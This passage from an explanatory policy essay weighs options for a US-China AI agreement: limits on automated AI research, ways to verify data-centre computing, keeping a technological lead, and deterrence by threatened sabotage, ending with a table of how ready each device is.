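Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up the American lead, but argue that this is worthwhile because even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable. In Aarne and Petrie's model, however, with the values used earlier, a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning should refuse to sign at that level of risk.

However, the model treats extinction as no worse than losing the race. If the leader valued extinction at −5 instead of 0, racing would be worth 0.58, compared with 1 for the agreement, so the leader should sign. Two governments could therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to sign, if only one of them thinks losing the race is nearly as bad as extinction.

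The draft's sponsors believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once. They acknowledge that the political will does not exist and that progress in AI could make the agreement less effective. A year later, both problems remain and models have become far more capable.

### Slowing automated research

A narrower agreement would slow only the part of AI development in which AI systems build better AI systems. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warn that automated research could make AI improve faster than people can understand or control it, and that no company or country could easily slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

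The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whose essays later proposed specific limits, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked for the ability to slow down rather than an actual slowdown, and their signatures did not bind their employers. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he also signed to establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. Such common knowledge could matter a good deal in a stag hunt, but it would change nothing in a prisoner's dilemma.

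The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, considered the employees' request and found the word "pacing" too vague. It proposes a conditional rule instead. Experts would identify which kinds of automated research were likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If developers crossed a threshold, the government would encourage them to move chips and staff to making AI safer, preparing society for its effects, or spreading existing AI more widely. Under this rule, AI could still improve much faster than it does now.

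A limit on automated research would restrict each party less than a halt to large training runs, so governments might accept it more readily. It would be harder to verify in one respect, because the forbidden activity looks so much like the permitted one. Suppose two developers each have 100,000 chips and promise to use no more than 20,000 for automated research. The chips doing research and the chips serving customers would all be running finished models, and a developer could even disguise research by having a friendly customer order it.

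The developers could make the promise easier to check by putting the 20,000 research chips in a separate building. Network taps at the other sites could then confirm that nearly all the work there came from outside customers, and auditors could investigate the largest of those customers. These checks would miss some small projects, but a developer would find it difficult to hide a project that used half of its chips.

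Amodei proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor. This rule depends on dates rather than the content of the work, and it would allow at most four to six such steps a year. The parties would still have to agree on what made a model "much stronger", and a developer might split one large improvement into several small ones to avoid the wait.

### Preparing to verify a deal

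IFP made 23 recommendations, most of them meant to be worthwhile even if the dangers of automated research turn out to be small. Six concern verification. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests advanced models, would lead a consortium with industry to build and deploy verification tools. The consortium would set up test sites for researchers, offer prizes funded by philanthropists and coordinate the construction of one fully verifiable data centre. Two government research agencies would fund further work, and intelligence agencies would develop ways to monitor computing in other countries without their cooperation.

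A complete data centre would allow much larger tests than those published so far. Chinese engineers could also examine and criticise it, if the United States let them in. IFP wants American officials to use the new dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare verification measures. This would give the talks a practical task before either country had to promise anything.

Harack and colleagues expect governments to be able to verify rules on data-centre computing within a few years if they try hard, and Scher and colleagues think checking is practical because the chips are expensive and specialised. Sceptics can point out that the security of existing chips has been broken, that power meters miss some hidden computation, and that governments knew of breaches of past arms agreements and did little. The optimists are more convincing about very large training runs in known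 buildings, and the sceptics about small hidden clusters and research, which matter more as developers learn to do more with less computing.

### Staying ahead

Some American officials would rather rely on a technological lead than on China's promises. Bessent has called American companies' lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership, according to The Straits Times.

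IFP wants the United States to keep both its lead in AI and the option of a deal with China. Seven of its recommendations would extend that lead, for example by tightening controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and protecting model weights from theft. A country that is six months ahead can spend three months on safety and still be ahead. Keeping a lead also doesn't require inspectors in American data centres.

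But a lead helps only if the leader uses some of it to slow down, and competing American companies have little reason to do so unless the government makes them. An American lead also makes an agreement less attractive to China. Xinhua reports that Xi wants relations based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", and a treaty that froze Chinese developers in second place would be hard to present in those terms. If China's leaders expected the United States to turn its lead into lasting dominance, they would face the shifting-power problem of a declining state. The United States could ease that fear by offering chips or access to models in return for inspections, but this would shrink the lead that the controls were meant to protect.

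### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. They argue that a state that sees a rival bidding for AI dominance can sabotage the project, perhaps starting with covert cyberattacks on training runs and escalating, if necessary, to physical attacks on data centres. If every major power expects this, none should try to race ahead. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argue that it describes the situation states already face as well as a policy they should adopt. To make deterrence more stable, they recommend that states make clear how they would escalate and build data centres far from cities.

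The approach has advantages. It relies on existing intelligence agencies, and no one has to sign anything. It also resembles the last resort in Scher and colleagues' draft.

A rival might not believe the threat in time. Suppose A thinks B's project has a 20 percent chance of giving B lasting dominance, which A counts as a loss of 100. Sabotage that halved this chance would reduce A's expected loss by 10. If A expects to lose 30 from B's retaliation, it won't attack. It would attack only once it put the project's chance of success above 60 percent, and B might then be months from finishing. Covert cyberattacks would provoke less retaliation, so A could use them earlier, but they would probably also cause shorter delays.

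To deter a dangerous AI project by threatening sabotage, a government would also have to recognise the project. A huge data centre is easy to find, but a decisive improvement in automated research might happen on chips that appeared to be doing ordinary work, so a government might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. An agreement could reduce both risks by making the evidence clearer, so deterrence by sabotage is better as a backup for verification than as a substitute for it.

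### How ready the devices are

The table compares the devices as the United States and China might use them in an AI agreement. The readiness entries are as of December 2026.

| Device | Readiness | Who must agree | Main weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Incident channel and dialogue** | Agreed, with few public details | Both governments, which have done so | Silence is hard to detect and carries no stated penalty |
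| **Human control of military decisions** | Announced by the United States, with no published rules | Both governments and their armed forces | Nobody outside a command system can see a breach |
| **Conditional treaty** | Familiar from other treaties | Every state whose signature it requires | One required state can block it |
| **Compute threshold** | Simple to write, and already used in California's law | Both governments | Better training methods weaken it |
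| **Register of chips** | Feasible for new chips, incomplete for old ones | Chipmaking countries, owners and cloud companies | Hidden stocks and small sites |
| **Network taps, power sensors and reruns** | Designs and small tests | Both governments and data-centre owners | No public test of a complete system at full scale |
| **Attestation by existing chips** | Available in some chips | Both governments, which must trust the makers | Owners with physical access can break it |
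| **Chips that enforce rules** | Probably years away in a highly secure form | Chipmakers and every state that approves the rules | Backdoors, vetoes and secret bypasses |
| **Chips held abroad as a deposit** | Proposal only | The owner, its rival and the host country | The host or the owner may seize them |
| **Automatic sanctions** | Used against Iran in 2025 | The states that would apply them | Major powers can refuse to take part |
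| **Deposit in a smart contract** | The software exists, but no AI agreement uses it | Both depositors and whoever reports breaches | It depends on a trusted report and can seize only the deposit |
| **Ban on dangerous research** | Draft text, with weak means of checking | Both governments, companies and universities | Ideas leave little physical evidence |
| **Threat of sabotage** | Possible now | Nobody | The threat may come too late, hit the wrong target or start a war |
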